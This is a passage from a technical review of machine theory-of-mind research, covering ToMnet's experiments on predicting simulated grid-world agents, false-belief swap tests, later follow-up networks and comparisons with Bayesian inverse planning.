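|---|---|---|
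| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The action once | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| The action five times out of five | 0.99 | 0.40 |

An observer who sees an agent step left once learns almost everything about how it behaves if it belongs to the first species, but very little if it belongs to the second. ToMnet's predictions approximated the exact Bayesian values, although nobody had given it Bayes' rule or the value of α. Its two-number character embedding also separated the agents by how often they had taken each action, which is the only information about an agent that the exact calculation uses.

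Counting the training encounters shows why. At α = 0.01, when the network has seen one past action and it was "left", the agent's next action is also "left" in 96% of encounters. True probabilities get the best logarithmic score, so training pushes the network towards 0.96. The same holds for every other history the network might see. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes this as turning hard probabilistic inference into curve fitting. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that the result should surprise nobody. They included it to make the point that reasoning about other agents begins with an inference problem.

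Later, more detailed work supports this explanation. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained small networks with memory on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, all simple enough to have a known best solution. One was a Dirichlet problem with three outcomes instead of five actions. The trained networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian ones. Mikulik and colleagues also found that they could translate a network's internal state into the exact predictor's running record of the evidence, or the reverse, and still get nearly the right forecasts. So the networks resembled Bayesian predictors in how they stored evidence as well as in what they predicted. This comparison requires an exact answer, which isn't known for most interesting agents.

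### Agents from the wrong species

A network that has learned a prior from one species will apply it to others. When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested each ToMnet on species with a different α, it predicted actions less accurately than a network trained on the species being tested. An exact Bayesian observer with the wrong α also makes worse predictions. The table gives the expected loss for such an observer after one observed action. Assigning equal probability to all five actions would give a loss of 1.61.

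| Observer's assumption | Agents with α = 0.01 | Agents with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 0.21 | 3.50 |
| α = 3 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

Expecting rigid agents and meeting varied ones is a much worse mistake than the reverse. An observer that expects varied agents is too cautious in predicting rigid ones, but still does better than guessing. An observer that expects rigid agents assigns a probability of 0.96 to a repetition that happens only a quarter of the time, and predicts much worse than if it had ignored the evidence. Better training on the same species would not help, because it would only bring the network's predictions closer to the exact probabilities for rigid agents, which are wrong for varied ones.

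Training on a wider range of agents helps. The researchers trained one ToMnet on both species, and it learned to adjust its forecasts to the species the agent seemed to belong to. An exact observer that starts by considering the two species equally likely would do much the same. If it sees the same action twice, the probability that the agent is from the rigid species rises to 0.79, and the forecast probability of seeing that action a third time is 0.84. If it sees two different actions, the probability of the rigid species drops to 0.05.

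Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove related results for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that learns numerical functions from a few examples. When the functions come from several families, uncertainty about which family is correct shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. They also show that unfamiliar inputs, which for ToMnet would be strange mazes, add a penalty proportional to their distance from the training inputs. The theorem assumes that the functions, which correspond to ToMnet's agents, come from the families used in training, so it does not cover a new species of agent.

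### Agents that want one object

In the second set of experiments, the agents had goals. Each grid was 11 by 11, with up to four random walls and four objects of different colours. Consuming an object ended the episode and brought a reward. The researchers drew each agent's four rewards from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, so that almost all the reward was for one favourite object. The penalty was 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The agents saw the whole grid and planned perfectly, much like the agents that inverse planning assumes, but ToMnet had to learn this from their behaviour.

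In the first experiment, ToMnet received one complete past episode of an agent's behavior and the starting state of a new grid. Its predictions of the agent's next action, target object and route resembled what the agent did, though Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this match only qualitatively.

The second experiment gave ToMnet much less information. It saw between zero and ten snapshots, each showing a single action from a different past episode. Its predictions improved with the number of snapshots, but were better than chance even with none, because the whole species shares some behaviour, such as a tendency to move out of corners. If walls shut an agent in with only one object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would take it, even if past behaviour suggested that it preferred another. This is correct, because consuming any object ends the episode and its penalties. An observer that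 had only learned to associate each agent with a colour would get this wrong.

The researchers never trained ToMnet to output the agents' rewards, but when they plotted its two-number character embeddings of 100 agents, the agents were grouped by favourite object. This also happened when ToMnet had to predict only the next action. The favourite object evidently summarises these agents so well that training to predict actions is enough for ToMnet to represent it. However, this species made such a result more likely, because its members differed in hardly anything else.

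In the third experiment, the researchers added a second difference between agents by raising the penalty per move from 0.01 to 0.5 for one agent in five. Ten extra steps lower an ordinary agent's total by only 0.1, which is small compared with a reward close to 1. For an agent with the higher penalty, two extra steps cancel out the whole reward, so it generally takes whichever object is nearest. The researchers call these agents *greedy*.

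ToMnet needed only one past trajectory to predict the two kinds of agent differently. If an agent had taken a long detour to reach the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from any position in a new grid. If an agent had taken the shortest path to a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would go for whatever was close.

Going to the nearest object is weaker evidence than making a long detour. A greedy agent almost never makes a long detour, so a detour practically rules out greed. But an ordinary agent's favourite is the nearest of four objects about a quarter of the time. A rough calculation with Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5 that an agent that went to the nearest object is greedy. Similarly, ToMnet predicted a repeat of the green object less confidently than a repeat of the orange one. Inverse planning can reach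 the same conclusion if somebody adds the penalty for moving to its list of unknowns, whereas ToMnet needed only examples of both kinds of agent.

### Neural networks as agents

The agents so far followed rules that the researchers had written. In the third set of experiments, the agents were themselves neural networks, trained by *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect reward. These agents were competent but imperfect.

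Their task had two stages. An agent got a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal and another 1 for then consuming its preferred object. Any other object ended the episode with no reward. There were three species:

- *Blind* agents received only their own last action and reward, but had a memory.
- *Sighted, stateless* agents saw a 5-by-5 window around themselves and had no memory, so they could only react to what was in view.
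- *Sighted, stateful* agents had both the window and a memory.

The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents (ten networks for each combination of three species and four preferred objects) and tested it on another 120. For each agent, its input was four complete past episodes and the current episode up to a random moment. ToMnet used all three of its networks because an agent's behaviour now depended on what had happened in the episode as well as on its character. The sighted, stateful agents can also hold false beliefs, and the researchers later used them in a version of the Sally-Anne test.

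To find out what each embedding contributed, the researchers trained versions of ToMnet without one or both. The table shows the average action loss on the test agents. The last column converts this loss to a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to the agents' actual actions.

| Embeddings | Action loss | Typical probability of the true action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.33 |
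| Mental-state only | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.48 |

Blind guessing would give a loss of 1.61 and a probability of 0.20. The version with neither embedding still receives the query state, which alone raises the probability to 0.33 because the positions of walls and objects help predict any agent's next step. Past episodes improve predictions more than the current episode does, and using both gives the best results. Even a perfect observer's average probability would be below 1, because these agents choose partly at random.

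The full network did almost as well on new agents as on those it had trained on, with losses of 0.73 and 0.72. The version with only the mental-state embedding had a much wider gap, with losses of 0.98 on new agents and 0.83 on those it had trained on.

The character embedding helps even more in predicting which object the agent consumes. The loss for that prediction was 0.36 with neither embedding, 0.30 with only the mental-state embedding, 0.16 with only the character embedding, and 0.14 with both. We would expect this if the character embedding records the agent's favourite object.

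To check whether the full network used its embeddings, the researchers also swapped them between agents in the same batch. Using another agent's character embedding raised the action loss from 0.73 to 1.69, which is worse than blind guessing, and using another agent's mental-state embedding raised it to 1.20. The predictions therefore depend heavily on both embeddings. But each swap replaces an entire embedding, so the test does not show whether some part of it represents a belief or a desire.

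ToMnet's maps of where each agent would go also differed sensibly by species, which it had to infer from the agent's past behaviour. It predicted that blind agents would carry on until they hit a wall and then turn, that stateless agents would take any object they came across, and that stateful agents would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

### Left-hand and right-hand wall followers

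ToMnet trained poorly when its character embedding had only two numbers, which was too few for this task. Eight numbers worked, but Rabinowitz and colleagues could find little structure in them. A network can spread the same information across eight numbers in many ways, and ordinary training doesn't favor the ones that are easy to interpret.

They therefore added an *information bottleneck*. In this version, the character net outputs a mean and a spread for each number instead of a fixed value, and the prediction net receives a random draw. A penalty applies whenever these distributions differ from a standard bell curve, the same for every agent:

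L_bottleneck = β × D_KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

Here *q* is the distribution for this agent, *p* is the standard bell curve, and D_KL measures how much they differ. (This β is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β of softmax choice.) The researchers increased β gradually from 0 to 0.01 during training. The penalty grows with the amount of information the network keeps about an agent, so the network keeps only what improves its forecasts enough to outweigh the penalty. The mental-state embedding had the same kind of bottleneck.

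The resulting eight numbers were much easier to interpret. Four went unused, two indicated the agent's species, and two indicated its preferred object. For blind agents, the two preference numbers kept the standard bell-curve distribution, because agents that cannot see the objects show no sign of a preference in their behaviour.

The embeddings also separated the sighted, stateless agents into two clusters, a division the researchers had not known about. By comparing ToMnet's forecasts for the centres of the clusters, they found that agents in one cluster explored the maze anticlockwise and those in the other clockwise. These are the two classic ways to get round a maze without memory, by keeping a wall always on the right or always on the left. Each agent had learned one of them during its own training.

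This is the paper's best evidence that people can learn something about agents from a model trained to predict them. A hand-written model would have included wall following only if its author had thought of it. But ToMnet produced only two clusters of points. People had to notice them, choose what to compare and recognise the pattern, which was easy because wall following is well known and a small maze is easy to draw.

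### A narrow population and a full view

The test agents were new to ToMnet, but they had the same design, task and training method as the agents used to train it. For each type of agent, the researchers trained 33 networks with different random starting weights, kept the 20 that earned the most reward, and split these at random into ten for training ToMnet and ten for testing it. The population of 120 agents was also less varied than its size suggests, because it came from 30 networks, each in four versions. For example, the researchers turned an agent that preferred blue into one that preferred pink by swapping the two colours in its input. The good results on test agents show that ToMnet can recognise new members of a familiar population. The experiment with random agents gives a better idea of how it would perform on an unfamiliar population.

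ToMnet's quick adaptation also depends on a great deal of earlier experience. It trained on 32 million encounters with 120 agents, an average of about 267,000 per agent. That is feasible when the agents are programs in a simulator, but recordings of people are much scarcer.

ToMnet received the whole grid as input, so its predictions never had to account for an agent that had information ToMnet lacked. Each grid contained one agent, and ToMnet did not act in it. Rabinowitz and colleagues list richer environments, an observer with a limited view, and an observer that acts among other agents as future work.

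### Teammates in a kitchen

*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) puts a ToMnet inside a member of a team. The team plays a version of Overcooked, a game in which two players put onions in pots, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. A counter in the middle of the kitchen makes it hard for either player to do everything alone.

The observer is now one of the cooks. It predicts its teammate's behavior from its own partial observations, and because the teammate reacts to it, its own role is an extra input to all three networks. ToMnet predicts the teammate's next action and which events in the kitchen the teammate finds rewarding or unpleasant. A separate diffusion model uses the two embeddings to generate a plan for the whole team. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Here, the result is a sequence of future observations.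 The cook follows the plan until the kitchen no longer looks as predicted, then makes a new one.

Sequeira and colleagues defined seven roles, including a cook, a server and a player that only follows the other player. They trained a pair of agents for each of the 21 combinations of different roles, and recorded 1,000 games per pair as training data. Then they teamed a ToMCAT agent with one of the trained agents for 500 games. Each soup served earned the team 20 points.

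The team averaged 23.5 points when the ToMCAT agent had four past games showing how its kind of teammate played. It averaged 14.2 with a planner that received only the agent's own role, and 10.9 with one that received neither the role nor the embeddings, so most of the gain came from the embeddings. Two agents that had trained together scored 42.0, but with that approach every pair has to be trained separately.

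Without past games, the ToMCAT agent had to learn about its teammate during the game, and the advantage nearly vanished. The team averaged 12.5 points, against 10.6 without the embeddings or the role, a difference that was not statistically significant. The planner that received only its own role did slightly better, at 14.2. With past games, ToMnet gave the teammate's true role a probability close to 1 from the start. Without them, the probability rose as the game went on but averaged no more than 0.89. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was the training data, in which ToMnet always had four past games and every agent played with a partner it had trained with. As with the random agents, the network was much less useful in conditions it had not trained for.

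*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), which also studies teamwork in Overcooked, replaces open-ended embeddings with a fixed list of intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile. Its network learns from labels provided by the game and outputs a probability for each intention. People can read these outputs directly, but the network can't identify intentions that aren't on the list.

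### Making artificial agents understandable

Rabinowitz and colleagues hoped ToMnet would become an interface between artificial agents and people, and the wall followers show how it could. But ToMnet is itself a neural network, so unless its embeddings are readable, people who use it to understand an opaque agent have a second opaque system to interpret. The eight-number embedding was unreadable until the researchers added the bottleneck, and even then they had to colour the points by species and preferred object, which they already knew, to interpret it.

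Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, that nobody can change a single belief or desire in ToMnet's embeddings to see what the agent would do then. Their own network has a separate output for each belief and desire. It watches simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations, some of which a pedestrian may wrongly believe are closed. From past walks, it estimates how much the pedestrian likes each destination and how likely the pedestrian is to think it is open. The last part of the network predicts the destination using only these 48 numbers and a summary of the current walk, so a user can change the pedestrian's belief about a café from open to closed and see the new prediction.

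This restriction did not make the network less accurate. For pedestrians with combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training, it identified the right destination in 51.9% of cases once it had seen the whole walk. A similar network that learned from the same labels, but could use its embeddings freely, was right in 43.6%. The restricted network estimated beliefs poorly. On a standard measure of how well it identified the places that pedestrians wrongly thought closed, it scored 33.3%, where 100% is perfect and a network that called every place open would score zero. Training also requires the true beliefs and preferences of every pedestrian in the data. Doering and colleagues could supply these because they had programmed the pedestrians, but recordings of real people do not include them.

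## The false-belief test for ToMnet

Rabinowitz and colleagues adapted the Sally-Anne test for agents that see only a 5-by-5 window and act partly on memory, to find out whether ToMnet's predictions account for the agents' false beliefs.

### Objects that swap places

As before, each agent had to reach a subgoal and then take its preferred object. When it stepped on the subgoal, there was now a 10% chance that the four other objects would swap places at random. The agent could see changes only inside its window, which reached two squares in each direction. If all the changes happened outside the window, the swap did not affect its next action. The agents had trained in mazes with swaps, so they had learned to keep searching when an object was not where they had last seen it.

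The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others. Its input again showed the whole grid, including any swap, but not which part the agent could see.

For the first test, the researchers designed mazes by hand. The agent saw its preferred blue object, had to walk away from it to reach the subgoal, and would normally turn back to the left to collect it. The researchers moved every agent along this path and varied its length, so that the blue object's original place was sometimes in view from the subgoal and sometimes not. They scored how much a swap reduced the probability of turning back:

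reduction = [π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)] / π(left | no swap)

For example, if the probability of a step left is 0.8 without a swap and 0.08 with one, the reduction is 90%. A swap made the agents much less likely to turn back when the old place was within two squares, but had no effect when it was further away. ToMnet predicted both patterns. An observer that used the objects' real positions would mispredict what agents do after unseen swaps, and one that ignored swaps would mispredict what they do after visible ones.

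### Swaps in ordinary mazes

The researchers also tested ToMnet in randomly generated mazes. They let each agent act until it reached the subgoal, kept the episodes in which it had seen its preferred object on the way, and compared what it would do next with and without a swap. They measured the difference by the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

D_JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ D_KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ D_KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

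*P* and *Q* are the agent's action probabilities in the two cases, and *M* is their average. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If a swap changes an agent's probability of going left from 0.8 to 0.05 and of going right from 0.05 to 0.8, and the other three actions stay at 0.05, the divergence is about 0.58.

Swaps within two squares often changed what the agents did next, while swaps further away had no effect. ToMnet's predictions followed this pattern but without a sharp boundary at two squares, since it predicted that more distant swaps would also have some effect.

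ToMnet also predicted that agents would correct their mistakes. An agent that returns to its target's old location finds the wrong object there and starts to search, so even an unseen swap changes where it spends its time later in the episode. ToMnet's forecasts of the agent's route reflected this change, although its forecast of the next step hardly changed.

The researchers then trained a ToMnet on agents with different fields of view, from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. It had to infer from past episodes how far each agent could see, and it correctly predicted that the 9-by-9 agents would respond to more distant swaps than the 3-by-3 agents. The 3-by-3 agents reacted more strongly to a swap right beside them. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that this is because a 3-by-3 agent may lose sight of the object if it takes one wrong step, while an agent with a wide view can react a step late and still see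 it. An agent that doesn't react at once may therefore still have seen the swap.

### Training without swaps

The researchers were most surprised that ToMnet did not need any swaps in its training data. They trained one version on the same agents in mazes where objects never moved, and its results in the ordinary mazes, which included swaps, showed the same pattern as those of the version trained with swaps. The agents had still trained with swaps, so only this version of ToMnet lacked training on them.

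In this training data, every object an agent has seen is still where the agent saw it. An observer could therefore predict an agent's return to the blue object from the current map alone. Such an observer would fail the test, because it would expect the agent to go to the object's new place. But the data also contain many agents that don't yet know where the blue object is. These agents explore instead of heading straight for it, although the observer can see it from the start. To predict them well, ToMnet had to learn that a distant object has little effect on an agent that hasn't been near it. This probably helped it predict what agents do after a swap.

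Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret the result to mean that ToMnet implicitly grasps that agents act on "their own persistent representations of the world", even mistaken ones. They argue that this grasp can arise simply from observing competent agents with limited views, and do not credit ToMnet's design for it. However, they had also trained the observed agents to estimate where every object was, so these agents' memories may have been more like a set of beliefs than the memories of agents trained only to collect rewards.

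A simpler interpretation is that ToMnet learned to predict an agent's next action from the cells near the agent and the agent's path so far. A swap beside the agent changes the nearby cells, so the prediction changes. A distant swap changes neither the nearby cells nor the path, so the prediction stays the same. ToMnet could infer an agent's field of view just by learning how close an object must be before the agent reacts to it.

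The soft boundary fits this simpler reading slightly better, because we would expect a gradual decline with distance if the network gives more weight to nearby cells. Uncertainty about how far an agent can see would also produce a gradual decline, but the first ToMnet had trained only on agents with 5-by-5 views, so such uncertainty probably doesn't explain it. This is weak evidence, because a network could represent beliefs and still be imprecise about the edge of an agent's view.

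D_JS measures whether a forecast changed, not whether it pointed to the object's old location. A swap outside the agent's window doesn't affect its next action, even if the agent is purely reactive and has no memory of where the blue object was. An observer could therefore score well on distant swaps without attributing any beliefs. The hand-built mazes are a stricter test because an agent turns back only if it remembers the object, but the researchers report the no-swap comparison only for the ordinary mazes. In ToMnet's favour, the researchers kept only episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object. If ToMnet correctly predicted the agent's return without a swap, the same forecast was also correct after an unseen swap.

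*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) says that ToMnet infers false beliefs "to a certain extent", and suggests that networks probably need some built-in assumptions about rational action. Its evidence for this need is that other networks had trouble distinguishing appearance from reality.

### Conditions that would separate the two readings

In these mazes, whether an agent can see a swap depends only on its distance. Mao and colleagues note that researchers generally create false beliefs in grids by changing distances or exchanging objects, so other grid tests may have the same limitation. Researchers could address this by using agents that cannot see through walls. They could train ToMnet on these agents without swaps, then swap objects that are two squares from the agent but behind a wall. ToMnet would predict a reaction if it had learned only that agents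 react to nearby cells, but not if it had learned what agents can see. The opaque barrier in Kano et al.'s experiment with apes served a similar purpose.

A second condition would keep the agent's path and current surroundings the same but change what it saw on the way. For example, the blue object could be left of the path in one episode and right of it in another, with both places out of view when the agent reaches the subgoal. A rule that uses only the agent's past positions and the cells currently around it would give the same prediction in both episodes, but the agent would turn back in different directions.

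The researchers could also move an object twice, first from A to B in front of the agent and then from B to C out of its sight. The agent should go to B, where it last saw the object, rather than to A or C.

A more elaborate rule could pass all these tests if it kept a record of what the agent could see at each step, but such a record is close to an estimate of what the agent believes. An experimenter could test whether ToMnet can combine this kind of record with a different desire by replacing the character embedding of an agent that prefers blue with that of an agent that prefers red, while keeping the current episode the same. ToMnet should then predict that the agent will return to where it saw the red object, even if that object has since moved. The mental-state net would have to process the episode again after the replacement, because it also uses the character embedding and may have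 recorded only what matters to an agent that prefers blue.

The most direct test would be to edit the estimate itself. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beliefs in feedback*, using transformers trained only to predict two simple automata that respond to each other's outputs. They could read the probability of each automaton's hidden states from a network's activations, and these probabilities almost exactly matched those an ideal Bayesian observer would calculate (*R*² of at least 0.992). They then replaced the estimate for one automaton with one from a different sequence. This moved the network's forecasts about 98% of the way to what the ideal observer would predict from the new estimate, though the method did not work for every process they tried.

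These automata have hidden states but no false beliefs about a maze, so the experiment provides a method for testing ToMnet but no evidence about it. To apply the method, researchers would need to find the part of the mental-state embedding that records where the agent last saw the blue object. If they changed that location from one corner to another, the predicted path should turn towards the new corner, while predictions that don't depend on the blue object should stay the same.

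### Predicting what agents report

The ToMnet described so far does not output an agent's beliefs, and beliefs that don't soon affect the agent's behaviour are hard to infer from ToMnet's forecasts. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained another version to predict beliefs directly. They took these beliefs from an extra output of the agents' own networks. For each of the four objects and the subgoal, this output gives the probability that it is on each of the 121 squares and the probability that it is absent. The agents had learned to make these estimates as accurate as their observations allowed.

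ToMnet received only the agents' movements and the state of the grid as input, and had to predict these probabilities along with the agents' behaviour. The additional loss was

L_belief = −Σ_k Σ_s *b*_k(*s*) ln *b̂*_k(*s*)

where *b*_k(*s*) is the probability that the agent gives to object *k* being in place *s*, and *b̂*_k(*s*) is ToMnet's estimate of it. ToMnet predicted that a visible swap would change the agent's reported beliefs and that an unseen one would not. It also predicted that agents with wider views would update their beliefs after more distant swaps, again with a soft boundary.

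With an information bottleneck, ToMnet's character embeddings separated the agents by field of view and preferred object. Blind agents and those with a 3-by-3 view were easy to distinguish, but agents with 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 views were not, because their past behaviour was so similar.

An agent's network computes its reported belief and its action from the same memory, so the two will usually agree. But the report does not cause the action, so removing the report from a trained agent would not change its path. Predicting the report correctly is therefore evidence about what is in the agent's memory, and only indirectly about why the agent moves.

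Rabinowitz and colleagues do not expect this method to scale in its current form. First, it needs examples of what other agents believe, and people reveal much less about their beliefs than the simulated agents did. Second, no observer can predict what somebody believes about every aspect of the world. They suggest that a future system might instead learn a compact summary of an agent's beliefs that it could query as needed.

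For the first problem, they point out that people have some access to their own mental states, which might provide enough examples, though biased and noisy ones. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) explores this idea. An observer with belief estimates predicted an actor's target better than one without, and its advantage was greatest when the actor could not yet see the target. We would expect belief estimates to help most in that case, since an actor that can see its target has little need to rely on beliefs about the target's location.

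### An observer that stores instances

An observer can pass a similar test without a deep network. In 2020, Nguyen and Gonzalez, in *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind*, built one from *instance-based learning*, a theory of how people make decisions from experience. The model stores instances, each consisting of a situation, an action and an outcome. It gives each instance an activation, which is higher if the instance occurred often or recently:

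*A* = ln Σ (*t* − *t*′)^−0.5 + noise

The sum runs over the times *t*′ at which the instance occurred, and *t* is the present. The probability of recalling an instance is proportional to exp(*A*/τ), with τ about 0.35. An action's value is the average of its stored outcomes, weighted by these probabilities, and the model picks the action with the highest value. Suppose an action had an outcome of 0 four steps ago and 1 on the previous step. Ignoring the noise, the recent outcome gets a weight of 0.88, so the action's value is 0.88.

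Nguyen and Gonzalez gave this observer the swap test with 100 agents of each of three kinds. One kind acted randomly, another used a simple form of reinforcement learning, and the third used instance-based learning, as the observer did. The swap occurred one to five squares away, and agents could see it up to two squares away. They used D_JS to measure the effect of a swap and compared the actual effect with the one the observer predicted. The observer's root-mean-square error was 0.242 for random agents, 0.071 for reinforcement learners and 0.048 for instance-based agents.

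The test was much easier than ToMnet's because the observer received the distance of each swap and learned how often the agent returned to the old place at each distance. The observer could pass by learning that agents usually return after distant swaps and seldom after close ones. Its failure with random agents is consistent with this. These agents seldom went back even after unseen swaps, and the observer predicted that they would respond to these swaps as if they had seen the objects move.

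Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, reported the swap test again and also compared the model with 198 people in grids without swaps. Both watched reinforcement learners and then predicted the learners' first step and final object in new grids. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the preferred object was not much further away than the nearest alternative, the model predicted the first step correctly 55% of the time and the object 60% of the time. When it was at least four squares further away, these figures dropped to 34% and 35%. The model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's.

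The participants also answered questions about false beliefs, other people's perspectives and nested beliefs (what X thinks that Y thinks). Their scores did not correlate significantly with how well they predicted the agents. Each set had only four questions, so the measure was crude. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that predicting agents in simple grids requires the ability that false-belief questions test.

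### Keys, doors and useful advice

*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compared ToMnet with a network called Trait-ToM. Trait-ToM uses the character embedding to generate the weights of two layers of the prediction net, rather than feeding the embedding into that net, so each agent in effect gets its own predictor.

The agents had to pick up a key of their preferred colour and take it to the door of the same colour. The 32 types of agent combined four colours, four fields of view and two ways of searching. Some agents wandered at random, while others guessed where an object was, went there to check, and guessed again if they were wrong. During training, the agents also revealed at each step whether they were finding, approaching or picking up an object.

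For the agents that tested guesses, Trait-ToM predicted the current intention correctly in 82.1% of cases and ToMnet in 75.9%. The two networks predicted the next action about equally well, with accuracies of 60.5% and 59.6%. Both did much worse when the researchers trained them on one agent type after another instead of mixing the types. In the harder of two orders, accuracy on intentions fell to 54.6% for Trait-ToM and 46.6% for ToMnet.

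In the false-belief test, the doors could swap places after the agent had picked up its key. The researchers again used D_JS to measure how much a swap changed the agent's later route, and correlated the true values with the predicted ones.

| Agent's field of view | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| 5 by 5 | 0.912 | 0.932 |
| 7 by 7 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| 9 by 9 | 0.850 | 0.864 |

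Trait-ToM's advantage is statistically significant but small. ToMnet's high correlations are more informative, because a different research group obtained them with a different kind of agent. But the training mazes could contain swaps, so the test is not a replication of the no-swap result.

Nguyen and colleagues also scored the networks by how well they helped an agent, an idea taken from experiments with infants. An assistant saw the whole maze and received a network's predictions. The doors swapped just after the agent collected its key. At any step, the assistant could tell the agent what to do or leave it alone. The agent always obeyed, but giving advice carried a penalty.

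One assistant followed a fixed procedure, working out the best action for the agent's predicted goal and intervening if the network predicted a different one. Another learned when to intervene through reinforcement learning. Agents with 3-by-3 views succeeded more often with any of the assistants than alone. Assistants using Trait-ToM had higher success rates than those using ToMnet, and their agents finished sooner. The Trait-ToM assistant trained with reinforcement learning also gave less advice.

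The success rate and the amount of advice measure different abilities. An assistant that knew an obedient agent's goal could guide it to the right door by giving instructions at every step, without considering the agent's beliefs. Predicting the agent's mistakes helps mainly by showing when advice is unnecessary. The smaller amount of advice is therefore better evidence than the success rate that Trait-ToM predicts false beliefs well, though it may also reflect better predictions of other mistakes.

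### Tests that require a longer memory

Some of the same researchers later called the swap test "simple to some extent" and made a harder one. In *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues limited the observer's view as well as the agent's, so that the observer saw only the room the agent was in. The agent starts in a room with keys, walks through a second room with distracting objects, and reaches a third room, where the colour of a box shows which key it needs. It then returns to the first room, where the keys may have changed places, and the observer sees where they are now. To predict where the agent will go, the observer has to remember the colour of the box and where the keys were at the beginning.

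ToMnet compresses an agent's history into a summary and can lose the details of individual moments. A new network, ToMMY, stores those moments and retrieves the relevant ones, and it predicted the agent's route more accurately than ToMnet. Its retrieval weights were often highest for the moments when the agent first saw the keys and when it found the box. A record of what the agent had seen would be enough to make this prediction, unlike a rule based on nearby cells.

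*ToM2Vec* (2026) moves the Sally-Anne test to the cooking game Overcooked. It adds cupboards to the kitchen and has an observer watch two players follow a set pattern. After training to form compact summaries of its partners, the observer scored 0.88 over 50 runs. Without that training it scored 0.74, so the summaries can account for only a small part of its success.

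## Learned and Bayesian observers compared

Inverse planners and ToMnet both turn an agent's past actions into a summary of the agent, then use the summary to forecast what it will do next. The inverse planner's summary is a posterior over kinds of agent, *m*, each with its own goal, beliefs and tendency to make mistakes. Its forecast in state *s* is

P(*a* | past, *s*) = Σ π_m(*a* | *s*) × P(*m* | past)

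where the sum runs over the kinds of agent and "past" includes the current episode so far. ToMnet's summary is its two embeddings, written *e* here, and its prediction net *g* turns them into a forecast:

π̂(*a* | past, *s*) = *g*(*e*(past), *s*)

In principle, the two forecasts can be identical. Suppose researchers draw ToMnet's training agents from the inverse planner's prior, and those agents act exactly as its planner assumes. ToMnet's average action loss is then

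average loss = average entropy of P + average D_KL(P ‖ π̂)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the agents are even to an exact Bayesian observer, and training cannot change it. The divergence D_KL is zero if ToMnet's forecast equals the Bayesian one and positive otherwise, so ToMnet can reduce its loss only by moving closer to the Bayesian forecast. This is why ToMnet came close to that forecast for agents that acted at random. With more complicated agents, it may remain far from the Bayesian forecast because the network is too small or has seen too few examples.

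### Data, speed and unfamiliar situations

An inverse planner needs few examples or none, because researchers write its prior and its planner by hand. If they add a wall to a maze, the planner computes the new routes. ToMnet has to learn how walls change routes from many examples, but researchers did not have to describe any of the agents to it, including the wall followers.

ToMnet does most of its computing during training. If training takes 100 hours and an inverse planner needs 10 seconds per forecast, ToMnet uses less total computing time only after about 36,000 forecasts. An inverse planner can also search for longer in a difficult case, while ToMnet makes a single pass through its network for every forecast.

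The inverse planner is easier to inspect than a learned network. A researcher can look up the probability it assigns to "wants the blue object", change it and run the planner again. Doering and colleagues consider this the main strength of such models, and their reliance on hand-written assumptions the main weakness. They call their own network, which has separate outputs for beliefs and desires, a "structured amortized inverse" of the process that produces behaviour. They compared it with a Bayesian observer that had the right model of how their simulated pedestrians walk. Halfway through a walk, the network identified the destination in 36.3% of cases and the Bayesian observer in 34.8%. After the whole walk, the figures were 55.6% and 93.1%. Early predictions depend largely on a pedestrian's habits, which both observers could estimate from past walks. By the end, the Bayesian observer can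 infer the destination from the route because its model includes the fact that pedestrians take nearly the shortest path. The network also averages over all the steps of a walk, which dilutes the information from the last and most informative ones.

Both kinds of observer can fail when their assumptions are wrong. Because an inverse planner's assumptions are explicit, researchers can often work out in advance which agents it will misread. To find this out for a learned observer, they have to test it in situations its training left out. Two benchmarks from 2021 do this using the violation-of-expectation method from research on infants.

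### Measuring a machine's surprise

In both benchmarks, the observer watches *familiarisation* videos of an agent and then a test video with either an expected or a surprising ending. The observers in these comparisons mostly predict a path, a movement or a picture rather than a probability, so researchers measure surprise by how far the prediction was from what happened. Accuracy is the proportion of pairs of test videos in which the surprising ending gets the higher surprise score, and guessing gives 50%.

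In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) design the videos so that the surprising ending resembles the familiarisation videos more than the expected ending does. An observer that goes by appearance therefore tends to choose the wrong ending and scores below 50%. They argue that this method shows how an observer fails, as well as how often.

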